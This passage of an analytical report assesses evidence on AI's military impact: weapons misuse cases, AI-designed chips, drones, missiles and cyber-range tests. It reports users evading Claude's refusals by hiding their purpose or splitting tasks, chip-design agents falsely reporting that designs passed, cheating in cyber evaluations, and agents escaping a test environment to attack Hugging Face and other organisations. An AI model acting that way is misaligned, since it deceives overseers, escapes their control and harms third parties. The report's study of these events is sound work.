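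Anthropic expects the gap to close, but a single comparison can't show how quickly. Anthropic's companion threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and used some of the answers to train its models. If that data helped train K3, some of K3's ability came from Claude, and the size of the gap would depend partly on how well American companies can prevent such copying. The allegation comes from a competitor that also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips.

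### What real users attempted

The threat report describes six cases of conventional-weapons misuse that Anthropic disrupted: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons software or designs. The other two involved buying goods for Russian defence customers and collecting public information about a foreign weapon.

The Yemeni group went furthest, using Claude in place of human software engineers on a guided rocket that it test-fired. The test seems to have failed, because the group returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. In Russia, a team that Anthropic believes were freelancers wrote software for a drone swarm, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. In China, one user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages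 for a torpedo defence, and another built a tool for planning attacks on air defences.

These users already had expertise and access to hardware, so the cases show that people with weapons programmes find AI worth using, but not that AI can turn a novice into a weapons engineer. They also don't measure how much Claude helped, since nobody knows how far the users would have got without it. Anthropic could see only what the users did on its service, and it selected the cases because they were notable. None of the weapons cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, so they reveal little about how much the strongest models would help.

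The surveillance cases are closer to the intelligence tests. Anthropic describes a single operator in China who used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts, compiling files on religious leaders across Asia. A contractor in Mali used it as the main software engineer to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. None of this work required a scientific discovery, but it supports Anthropic's argument that the cost of analysts' time has protected people more than secrecy has.

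Claude refused some of the requests in these cases, and Anthropic's filters blocked others, but users got around both by hiding their purpose or splitting the work into small pieces. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that a revised policy, in force since 12 November, explicitly covers weapon guidance and control software. According to La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026), Anthropic says attempts to write such software prompted the change. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that models often marked civilians as targets in battlefield images, but it tested whether the models would help, not how accurate they were.

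### Known engineering and new technology

The flight tests required known engineering but no invention. Anthropic modelled the strike test on drones already in use in Ukraine, whose software flies the last few hundred metres after an operator chooses the target. Known algorithms also exist for all five Drone-Bench sub-tasks. Holder, who built a separate drone-control benchmark, notes that one of the functions it tests is "certainly well represented in LLM training data".

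Adapting known methods still takes skill. The models had to choose a method, make it work with an unfamiliar drone and find their own mistakes, which is much of what engineers do. This is some evidence that models can do the third of the five steps, turning results into a working design, although the design worked only in software.

Even a perfect score would not demonstrate invention, because a future model might solve the camouflage and decoy settings with a method that specialists have used for years. To show that the method was new, somebody would have to compare it with the best existing methods, including those that armed forces keep secret, and then test it on real equipment. Anthropic's team says it has yet to develop tests that would give early warning of more disruptive research.

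Cheaper engineering could still change who can fight effectively. Anthropic expects AI mainly to give new expertise to groups with few resources and extra capacity to states short of engineers or analysts, although both would still need materials and factories. This differs from the dominance that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe. If freelancers and a small group in Yemen can use the same models as a major power, better drone software may spread quickly without giving any country a lasting lead.

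## Communications, air defence and long-range strike: trials and combat use

Anthropic ran its drone tests only in simulation. Engineers have tried other AI-assisted systems on real chips, aircraft and missiles, and militaries have used a few in combat. These cases are better evidence about the later steps between a test score and a military advantage. But manufacturers and journalists use phrases such as "AI-designed" and "AI-powered" for very different achievements.

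In air-defence radar, an AI *invents* if it discovers a way of detecting aircraft that specialists didn't know. It *designs* if it produces a complete plan from which a factory could build a known kind of radar. It *optimises* if it improves part of a plan supplied by engineers, such as the shape of the antenna. It *operates* the radar if it decides where to point the beam or which echoes to report. Only invention would give a state something its rivals' engineers don't understand, though good design or operation can still win battles.

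Most AI programs now in military use are specialised for one job. A general agent such as Claude can do many jobs, using the same software tools as an engineer. Pruet and colleagues write that specialised models are already changing warfare but that more general ones may have the greatest potential to transform it. Amodei's "geniuses" are general agents, so a specialised program's success supports his claim only indirectly.

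### Radio chips

Radio chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. An engineer normally picks a familiar circuit, arranges standard components, simulates the result and adjusts it for months. In December 2024, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras described a different method in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*. They trained a neural network to predict how a flat pattern of metal would affect radio signals. A search program then tried many patterns and kept the most promising. MathWorks, whose software helped produce the training data, reports that this took minutes instead of weeks, and that the chips were made using a standard industrial process.

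The prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Kaushik Sengupta of the Princeton team. The designers made this comparison themselves, but it concerns real chips. Sengupta now leads a $10 million project with government and industry to develop the method, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

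Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, of the University of Southern California, developed a program that designs chips without machine learning, which Gruet (2026) describes in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. The program starts from an ordinary shape, adds or removes a tiny square of metal at random, simulates the circuit, and keeps the change only if the circuit improves. It takes between a few days and two weeks to do work that takes an expert team six months to a year. Tower Semiconductor, a commercial manufacturer, has made the chips. Gruet writes for the university, but specialists gave one of the papers on this work a best-paper award.

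Hashemi has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years and can't explain why the program's layouts are better than his own. Of the cases in this section, this one comes closest to invention. But the chips amplify and filter signals as older chips do, and the program relied on a simulator based on known physics, so the program is better described as a very powerful optimiser. It also had no knowledge of circuits, so a design that baffles experts isn't by itself a sign of superhuman intelligence.

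General agents have only recently begun to do this kind of work. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to design a satellite-navigation antenna with a built-in amplifier. In about two hours, the agent produced all the files a factory would need. An engineer wrote the specification, chose the amplifier's transistor, settled trade-offs and reviewed the results, but did not use the design software. The agent noticed from a data sheet that its first design exceeded the transistor's voltage limit and corrected it unprompted. It missed other faults, and the engineer found places during review where the board differed from the simulated version.

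In *TACS-RF*, Liang and Nagulu (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a harder task, designing a transmitter that works at around 245 GHz, for uses such as high-precision radar. The agent finished in under a week, and they estimate that a comparable manual design takes two to three months. People gave it a written procedure, two published transmitters as models and ready-made transistor layouts, and approved its work at several stages. In simulation, its transmitter put out 3.2 to 4.3 milliwatts, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for one of the published transmitters and 3.5 to 5.2 for the other. But it covered a band only 11 GHz wide, compared with 22 and 27 GHz for the published ones. The agent came close to expert work in much less time but did not clearly surpass it.

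Agents' own reports of success need checking. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 design an analogue-to-digital converter chip, a component that digital radios need. One agent started from a simplified description of an earlier human design and met the specification in 18.9 hours without help. Another, given only the specification, missed the deadline despite advice from a person and help from a stronger model. Agents sometimes reported that a design had passed when it hadn't. In one case, a software tool mishandled the interference between wires, which made the signal look about 8.5 times cleaner than it was. Checks by a separate supervising agent helped to expose the error.

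Yoshioka reports that the agents' converters used a little over half as much energy per step as published human designs made with the same process. But his simulations left out electrical noise and the small differences between manufactured parts, both of which occur in real chips. The reference design also helped the agents more than any other assistance they received, which makes the result more encouraging for a laboratory with a long record of similar devices than for one that wants a new kind of device.

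*RFChipAgent* (2026) lists the five best amplifier designs from a multi-agent system, only one of which met every requirement. One working design is enough if the test that picked it is sound, so wrongly passing a bad design is a more serious problem than producing designs that fail. Specialised software is also a strong competitor here. *COmPOSER* (Ghosh, Peri and colleagues, 2026) reports amplifier designs that performed comparably to experts' in simulation, and a productivity gain of 100 to 300 times.

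| Work | What did the designing | Device | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karahan and colleagues | Specialised neural network and search program | Radio chips, including an amplifier | Real chips |
| Chenna and Hashemi, described by Gruet | Search program without machine learning | Radio chips, including amplifiers | Real chips |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Specialised design software | Amplifiers | Simulation |
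| Heinrichs and colleagues | General agent | Satellite-navigation antenna | Simulation |
| Liang and Nagulu | General agent | Transmitter at around 245 GHz | Simulation |
| Yoshioka | General agent | Analogue-to-digital converter | Simulation |

Specialised programs designed every manufactured chip in the table. The devices that general agents designed existed only in software when the papers appeared. That could change quickly, because all three agent papers date from August to October 2026. Heinrichs and colleagues were already waiting for their prototype, and they think only models released since early to mid-2026 can sustain such long sessions reliably.

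The bottleneck formula applies here too. If a chip takes 10 weeks to design and 20 to manufacture and measure, cutting the design stage to one week shortens the project from 30 weeks to 21, making it about 1.4 times as fast. Agents would help more if they also got the chip right the first time, since every failed chip adds another 20 weeks.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Chip manufacturers forbid customers from sending confidential process data to a cloud model, so Yoshioka also tested models that a university could run on its own servers. Kimi K3 passed five of six design tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two. Neither could diagnose a fault from its symptoms. Weapons laboratories have stricter rules, but a government can arrange to run the best commercial models on classified networks, as the Pentagon has done with OpenAI's. A country without such an arrangement would have to rely on models it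 can download.

### Jamming

An armed force also has to keep its radios working when others are using the same frequencies or trying to block them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI on sharing frequencies in its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ended in 2019. Teams wrote software that let networks of radios choose their own frequencies and adapt to other networks nearby. The final used real radios, but an emulator simulated the signals' path between them. A University of Florida team won. The software operated radios that people had designed. The contest is only indirect evidence about war, because its rules rewarded teams for sharing frequencies, while a jammer tries to deny them to others.

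More recent claims about AI and jamming come mostly from Ukraine. In The Daily Signal's *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present*, three former senior US officials, Joseph Dunford, Frances Townsend and Michael Morell, write that Shield AI's V-BAT drone flew more than 35 missions in a year and coped with Russian jamming that was grounding many other American drones. They don't say how many missions failed, or separate the effect of the software from that of the rest of the aircraft. Even if 35 missions had all succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

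Anthropic modelled its simulated strikes on a better-documented Ukrainian method. Image software takes over from the operator for the last part of the flight, so the drone no longer needs its radio link. Grossman and Goldman (2026) write in *From Data to Victory* that drones using this method have defeated Russian jamming, and that the technique has existed in more expensive systems since the 1970s.

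Companies could now put this existing technique into cheap, mass-produced drones. In the terms used here, a specialised program operates the drone for a few moments. Grossman, of the University of Chicago, and Goldman, of the US National Security Agency, conclude that a military needs a model that is good enough and that it can build into its equipment, not the most advanced one. If they are right, a lead in frontier models may matter less on the battlefield than a lead in putting ordinary software to use.

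### Air defence

Software has operated air defences since at least the 1980s, because missiles can arrive too fast for people to respond. Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, described this history to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in October 2025. The crew of an American warship can switch on a mode in which the ship detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Militaries have not used such modes widely in war, and there have been accidents, including a couple of friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air-defence system in 2003.

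An even older example shows that a large military effect is poor evidence of advanced software. British controllers in the Second World War used a rule of thumb to direct fighters toward German bombers. According to Grossman and Goldman, it raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's height, and it saved several minutes each time.

DARPA's air combat experiments give the clearest record of how long it takes to move from a simulator to an aircraft. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights. It was given its opponent's exact position at all times, which a real pilot doesn't have. It also took head-on shots that pilots know about but avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The program used a known tactic more freely than people do, but didn't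 invent a new one.

AI software first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over in those fights, and that engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of critical software over 21 flights. It didn't announce who won. Three years had passed between the simulated victory and the first mock fight with real aircraft, even though the aircraft already existed. These were specialised programs operating an aircraft, and a new weapon would also need an airframe, sensors and a factory.

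Officials don't appear to have published any figure for how many air-defence interceptions AI made possible, either in tests for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, or in the 2026 war with Iran. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which destroy incoming attack drones, are used in combat, but it is often unclear how much they rely on software. Scharre said that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, that people controlled most of them remotely, and that the drones weren't really cooperating with one another. If people also control most of the interceptors remotely, the interceptors' success depends heavily on their pilots.

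### Why combat results are hard to interpret

Suppose an air-defence unit stops 40% of incoming drones in March and 64% in April, after new targeting software arrives. If the unit also received more interceptors in April and began sending two at each drone instead of one, the software may have contributed nothing to the 24-point increase, even though its manufacturer would naturally take credit for it. Two independent attempts with a 40% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

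Monthly figures can just as easily hide a real improvement. If the attacker switched to faster drones in April, the old software might have stopped only 20% of them. New software that stopped 40% would have doubled the unit's performance, but the figures would show no change.

Training and the enemy's mistakes also make it harder to tell how much a new technology contributed to a result. A crew that has fought for a month is usually better than one that has just arrived, whatever software it uses. Any defence looks better against an attacker who sends drones along the same valley every night than against one who learns from the losses. Units with new equipment are often also the best trained, because commanders don't hand it out at random.

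Scharre argues that what mattered most in past military revolutions was working out how to use a new weapon, more than getting it first or having the best version. This is another reason to doubt that a battlefield success is due to the technology alone. Drones have also helped keep the front in Ukraine static, because each side can see the other gathering for an attack. This important effect comes mostly from having many cheap cameras in the air.

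### The cruise missile that took 16 weeks

In The Daily Signal, Dunford, Townsend and Morell make the bolder claim that AI-driven manufacturing took the Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile (RAACM) from idea to flight test in 16 weeks, which they call revolutionary. The figure comes from the companies that made the missile, whose own account is narrower.

Divergent (2025), a Los Angeles manufacturer, announced in April that cruise missile *structures* had gone from "clean sheet" to first flight in 16 weeks. Its partner CoAspire, a small Virginia company, is the main contractor and had supplied the missile design. Divergent committed to delivering the first fuselages, wings and fins within ten weeks. It attributes the speed to a production system that combines "AI-driven design" with 3D printing and robotic assembly. The announcement doesn't specify what kind of AI Divergent used or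 how much time it saved. It suggests that software helped to design and optimise the missile's body, but it doesn't mention a general AI agent.

The concept was also older than 16 weeks. Naval News' *CoAspire Tests RAACM Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile* reports that the missile flew in March 2025, so the 16 weeks must have begun in about November 2024. Navy SBIR (2024), a document from the Navy's small-business research programme, already describes RAACM as an Air Force test vehicle. Trimble, in *Fresh Approach Ushers In New Era For Mass-Produced Cruise Missiles*, writes that CoAspire had settled three years earlier on a missile costing roughly $300,000 and shaped like a 500-pound bomb.

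CoAspire (2026) claims that it built and flew missiles four months (about 16 weeks) after receiving a contract, a count that probably leaves out the time spent deciding what to build. The company says 3D printing lowers its costs and lets it make changes quickly because it needs fewer special tools and less manual work. CoAspire's chief executive told Naval News that the flight was a "home run" that proved the missile's guidance and accuracy, but he couldn't share many details.

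A later Air Force test does not confirm the claim. In January 2026, a cruise missile detonated its warhead at a Florida test range less than 16 months after the first contract. It met all the test's primary objectives, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances standoff cruise missile program with live-fire test*. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force tests new, rapidly developed cruise missile*, reports that CoAspire and a competitor, Zone 5, both hold contracts in that programme. The Air Force didn't name the missile, and its announcement doesn't mention AI. The Aviationist's *Rusty Dagger Extended Range Attack Munition Tested from F-16* (2026) identifies the missile as Zone 5's Rusty Dagger, as does Molinelli (2026) in *Live test at Eglin for the ERAM*.

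Other companies have also built prototypes quickly. Polygon Journal's *U.S. Firms test Venom Autonomous Strike Aircraft* reports that Divergent and Mach Industries claim to have developed Venom, an autonomous strike aircraft, in 71 days. Lockheed Martin's *The CMMT Fast Track to Flight* describes a small cruise missile that first flew after ten months. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Research Laboratory Tests Draper Liquid Rocket Engine in Flight* quotes a contractor as saying it had a missile demonstrator ready to fly in eight months.

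| Vehicle | Time | Measured from | Measured to | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venom | 71 days | Start of development | Ready to fly | Manufacturers |
| RAACM | 16 weeks | "Clean sheet" for the structures | First flight | Manufacturers |
| Missile demonstrator with the Draper engine | 8 months | Contract | Ready to fly | Manufacturer |
| Lockheed Martin's small cruise missile | 10 months | Initial concept | First flight | Manufacturer |
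| Rusty Dagger | Under 16 months | Contract | Live-warhead test | US Air Force |

The rows can't be ranked because their timelines start and end at different points. Flying a prototype is much easier than proving that its warhead works. Lockheed Martin's test missile, for example, glided without power after its release. The maker of the missile demonstrator built on several years of earlier engine work and doesn't credit AI in its account of the eight months. Fast prototypes therefore don't require AI, although AI may have saved time on RAACM. To know how much it helped, someone would have to build a similar missile with the same printers and robots but without the AI.

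A prototype is also far from a weapon that can change a war. In July 2026, the Air Force was still evaluating RAACM for a programme meant to deliver 28,000 missiles in its first five years, an average of 5,600 a year, if Congress provides the money. The programme's success will depend more on factories, engines, explosives and budgets than on the 16 weeks. CoAspire's chief executive also sees value in quantity, because he expects some missiles to be lost on the way to their targets and wants enough for others to get through.

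Ukraine's attacks on Russia's Black Sea Fleet show that known technology can have large effects. According to Scharre, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives, which sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions.

### Submarine detection

OpenAI's scenario of tenfold faster progress in undersea sensing is hypothetical, and the published evidence on AI and submarines is far more modest. In December 2023, the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced that they were putting shared AI software on patrol aircraft to process the sounds picked up by floating sonar buoys. The software is specialised and helps crews operate sensors they already have. The ministers gave no detection rates, which navies have good reason to keep secret because an opponent could use them to work out how quiet its submarines need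 to be.

University researchers can publish their accuracy figures, but they mostly have to train their programs on recordings of tankers, tugs and ferries. A program's ability to tell one noisy ship from another is weak evidence that it could hear a submarine designed to be quiet. Grossman and Goldman call the shortage of good data in military fields "a fundamental limitation". Scharre adds that AI systems often perform badly outside their training data, and a new class of submarine would be outside it.

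Software can still improve existing sensors. If it let each buoy detect a submarine 10% farther away, each buoy would cover 21% more area, because area depends on the square of the distance. That would help guard a strait. But searching an ocean with a tenth as many buoys would require each one to detect submarines more than three times as far away. An improvement that large would probably need a different kind of sensor, and there is no public evidence that AI has produced one.

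### No known case of a new weapon principle

No AI agent is publicly known to have discovered a new weapon principle, meaning a physical effect or a way of fighting that specialists didn't know. The California radio chips are the nearest candidate, but a search program designed them, and they do a familiar job unusually well. The Ukrainian drones use a technique from the 1970s, and RAACM is a cheaper version of a familiar weapon. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power. They thought that either the models were not capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use so much output.

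This absence is only weak evidence about the future, because a state would try to hide such a discovery and agents have had very little time to make one. If general agents have been able to run professional engineering software for hours at a time only since early to mid-2026, the first weapons to depend on their ideas would still be in development. The US Air Force was proud of taking a missile based on known principles from contract to live-warhead test in under 16 months. At that speed, a weapon that an agent conceived in June 2026 would reach its first live-warhead test in about October 2027.

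## Cyber attack: test ranges and real networks

Cyber attack is the military field with the most direct evidence about AI agents, because the weapon is software. Testers can build a network from the same programs that real companies run, which makes the test much more realistic than flying a drone in simulated wind. The attacker also doesn't need a factory. If an agent finds an unknown weakness in a program and writes software that exploits it, that software may work the same day on a real network with the same weakness. One successful run can therefore cover what would be the second, third and fourth of the five steps for a missile.

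The most useful tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and doesn't sell any. In its simpler tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that such tests are too simple and unrealistic for judging advanced AI. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end.

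### The 32-step attack

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

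Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. For three successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten about 3% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about 3% of the time. The interval for six in ten is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their results would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time.

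A model can also double its completion rate on a long task without becoming twice as skilled, because small improvements at each step compound. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI later reported three of ten. These results fit a complaint from sceptics, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The complaint is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's model was unique, but not to doubt the ability itself, which two companies had reached within weeks of each other.

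### Doubling times

AISI also estimates time horizons from its narrower tasks, much as METR does for software, but it uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

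Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. If that horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would take almost two years to reach eight hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more.

There are only six such tasks, and few experts have timed themselves on them. AISI says it can't tell whether the two models represent an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The upward trend itself is fairly secure, because the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out.

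AISI limits each attempt at a narrow task to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, so the results understate what the newest models can do. But AISI also reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can greatly inflate a result if the testers count it as success, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A range with no planted route

The Last Ones contains weaknesses its designers planted, so an agent attacking it is partly solving a puzzle. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted weaknesses. It simulates the much better protected network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and took five months to build. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

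AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
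| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

These intervals describe how reliably a model beats one particular network. Twelve wins against Zero Energy are a sample of one network, so we can't use them to estimate what share of real networks the model could beat.

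Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is some of the best evidence so far that agents can do original applied research without help, though in a field where an experiment may take seconds and the result is usually obvious. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

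AISI's caveats are serious. It had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one important protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Because of a set-up error, the models also started further inside the network than intended, though without login details, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside.

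There was also no security team watching, which makes repeated attempts more likely to succeed. As an invented example, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. If each failure had an even chance of alerting a team that then locked the agent out, its chance would fall to about 46%. Repeated attempts are cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the cost of a long test on a range as about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

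Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

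### What "Critical" means

OpenAI had already reached a similar judgment about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, to selected customers first.

The level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. At this level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

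The designation is OpenAI's judgment about its own product. A company might apply the label too readily because it advertises the model's power, or too reluctantly because it brings restrictions. Zero Energy gives the judgment some independent support, because what AISI observed there is close to the second route to "Critical". Another test, by the security company Irregular, used real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This evaluation isn't fully independent, because Irregular worked on it with OpenAI.

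"Critical" describes what the model can do, but the public can't use all of those capabilities. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts on Astra would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones, which should make repeated attempts harder. A government with its own models or an agreement with OpenAI might not face these limits.

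### A contractor's index of 18 models

Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack an enterprise network, more models than anyone else here compared. It scored them from the network's logs, which is better than trusting a model's account of what it did. Seventeen got into the network, but only one could carry out every stage of an attack.

The company's Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores, one for finding weaknesses and one for progress through an attack. Claude Mythos came first with an index of 80, from scores of 74 and 86. The average can hide a low score on one of the two. A model with 20 for finding weaknesses and 100 for progress would have an index of 60, the same as a model with 60 on both, but only the second would be much use against software with no known weaknesses.

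Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, and in its report it urges the United States to speed up AI for both attack and defence. Both facts are reasons to treat the index as a vendor's study and wait for someone else to repeat it. The original ranking is also out of date, because the company has since tested newer models and revised it. The index's broad finding, that many models can do part of an attack but very few can do all of it, agrees with AISI's results from the first half of 2026.

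### Attacks on real organisations

Agents have also reached real systems. Booz Allen recounts that in late 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. While AISI was comparing two ranges in a set of 122 runs with seven models, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

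Unlike test ranges, these cases can show whether agents' abilities carry over to real networks. Hugging Face's network had real users and staff, and nobody had built it for an AI to attack. The incident shows that the abilities can carry over, at least sometimes. It doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody has counted all the organisations that agents tried and failed to enter.

The attacks on governments in autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and later confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Canada says govt networks likely hit by AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Canada said such attacks had probably hit its government networks too. According to an FBI notice cited in Infosecurity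 Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026), various groups had been using one publicly available tool around the world since at least August.

None of these reports makes clear how much of the work the AI did. An expert team might have broken in without the AI and used it to save time, or a much weaker team might have depended on it completely. AISI's range tests don't show which is more likely, because the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The attacks on governments, like the misuse cases that Anthropic reported, show that people find AI worth using, but not how much it helps them.

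The unauthorised actions are also a practical problem for armed forces, because an agent that is very good at breaking into networks can still be unsuitable as a weapon if it attacks the wrong ones. A general who orders an attack on one military network doesn't want the agent to spread to a neutral country's hospitals. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

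### Defenders and strategic effects

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems before an attacker reaches them, with full access to the code and settings. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud platform. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software.

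Whether this favours attack or defence depends partly on how many weaknesses an attacker needs. Suppose a network has 20, and the defender's AI has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. If the attacker can get in through any one of them, the defender has to fix all 20, and will do so only 12% of the time. But if the attacker needs a particular chain of five, fixing one is enough to break it, and even an AI with a 50% chance of fixing each will do that 97% of the time. Real networks have some weaknesses of each kind. The defender also has to install the repairs, and Haigh advises doing this within hours instead of days, which many organisations can't manage today.

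Even a successful break-in may have little military value. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, soon restored most of them, and said it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. Britain's pensions department had some online services down for days, according to Engadget. Both incidents were disruptive and costly, but neither caused a government to lose a war or change a policy. To affect a war, an attacker would have to disable something important at the right moment and keep it disabled while engineers tried to repair it. The Cooling Tower result makes attacks on industrial equipment more plausible, but it came from a simulated plant with nobody defending it.

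Espionage is the most likely exception. Stealing the design of a submarine or a radar could help a rival for decades, and the thief doesn't have to damage anything. Zero Energy simulates stealing access to valuable research, so it is more relevant to espionage than to shutting off a country's power.

### Whether other technologies will follow

Cyber attack meets almost every condition that helps agents. They can test an idea in seconds, software can check whether it worked, and copying a successful program costs nothing. In the bottleneck formula, nearly all the development time goes to work that AI can speed up. Very little of this applies to submarine sensors or missile defence, so for those technologies the cyber results support the first three steps at most.

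Some military work is closer to cyber, including flight software, radio signal processing and jamming methods. Cyber may be a fair precedent for this work once the simulators are good enough. AISI's staff knew the models well and had spent five months making the range difficult, but they still expected it to last much longer than it did. Engineers who are confident that agents can't do their own computer-based work should probably allow for a similar mistake.

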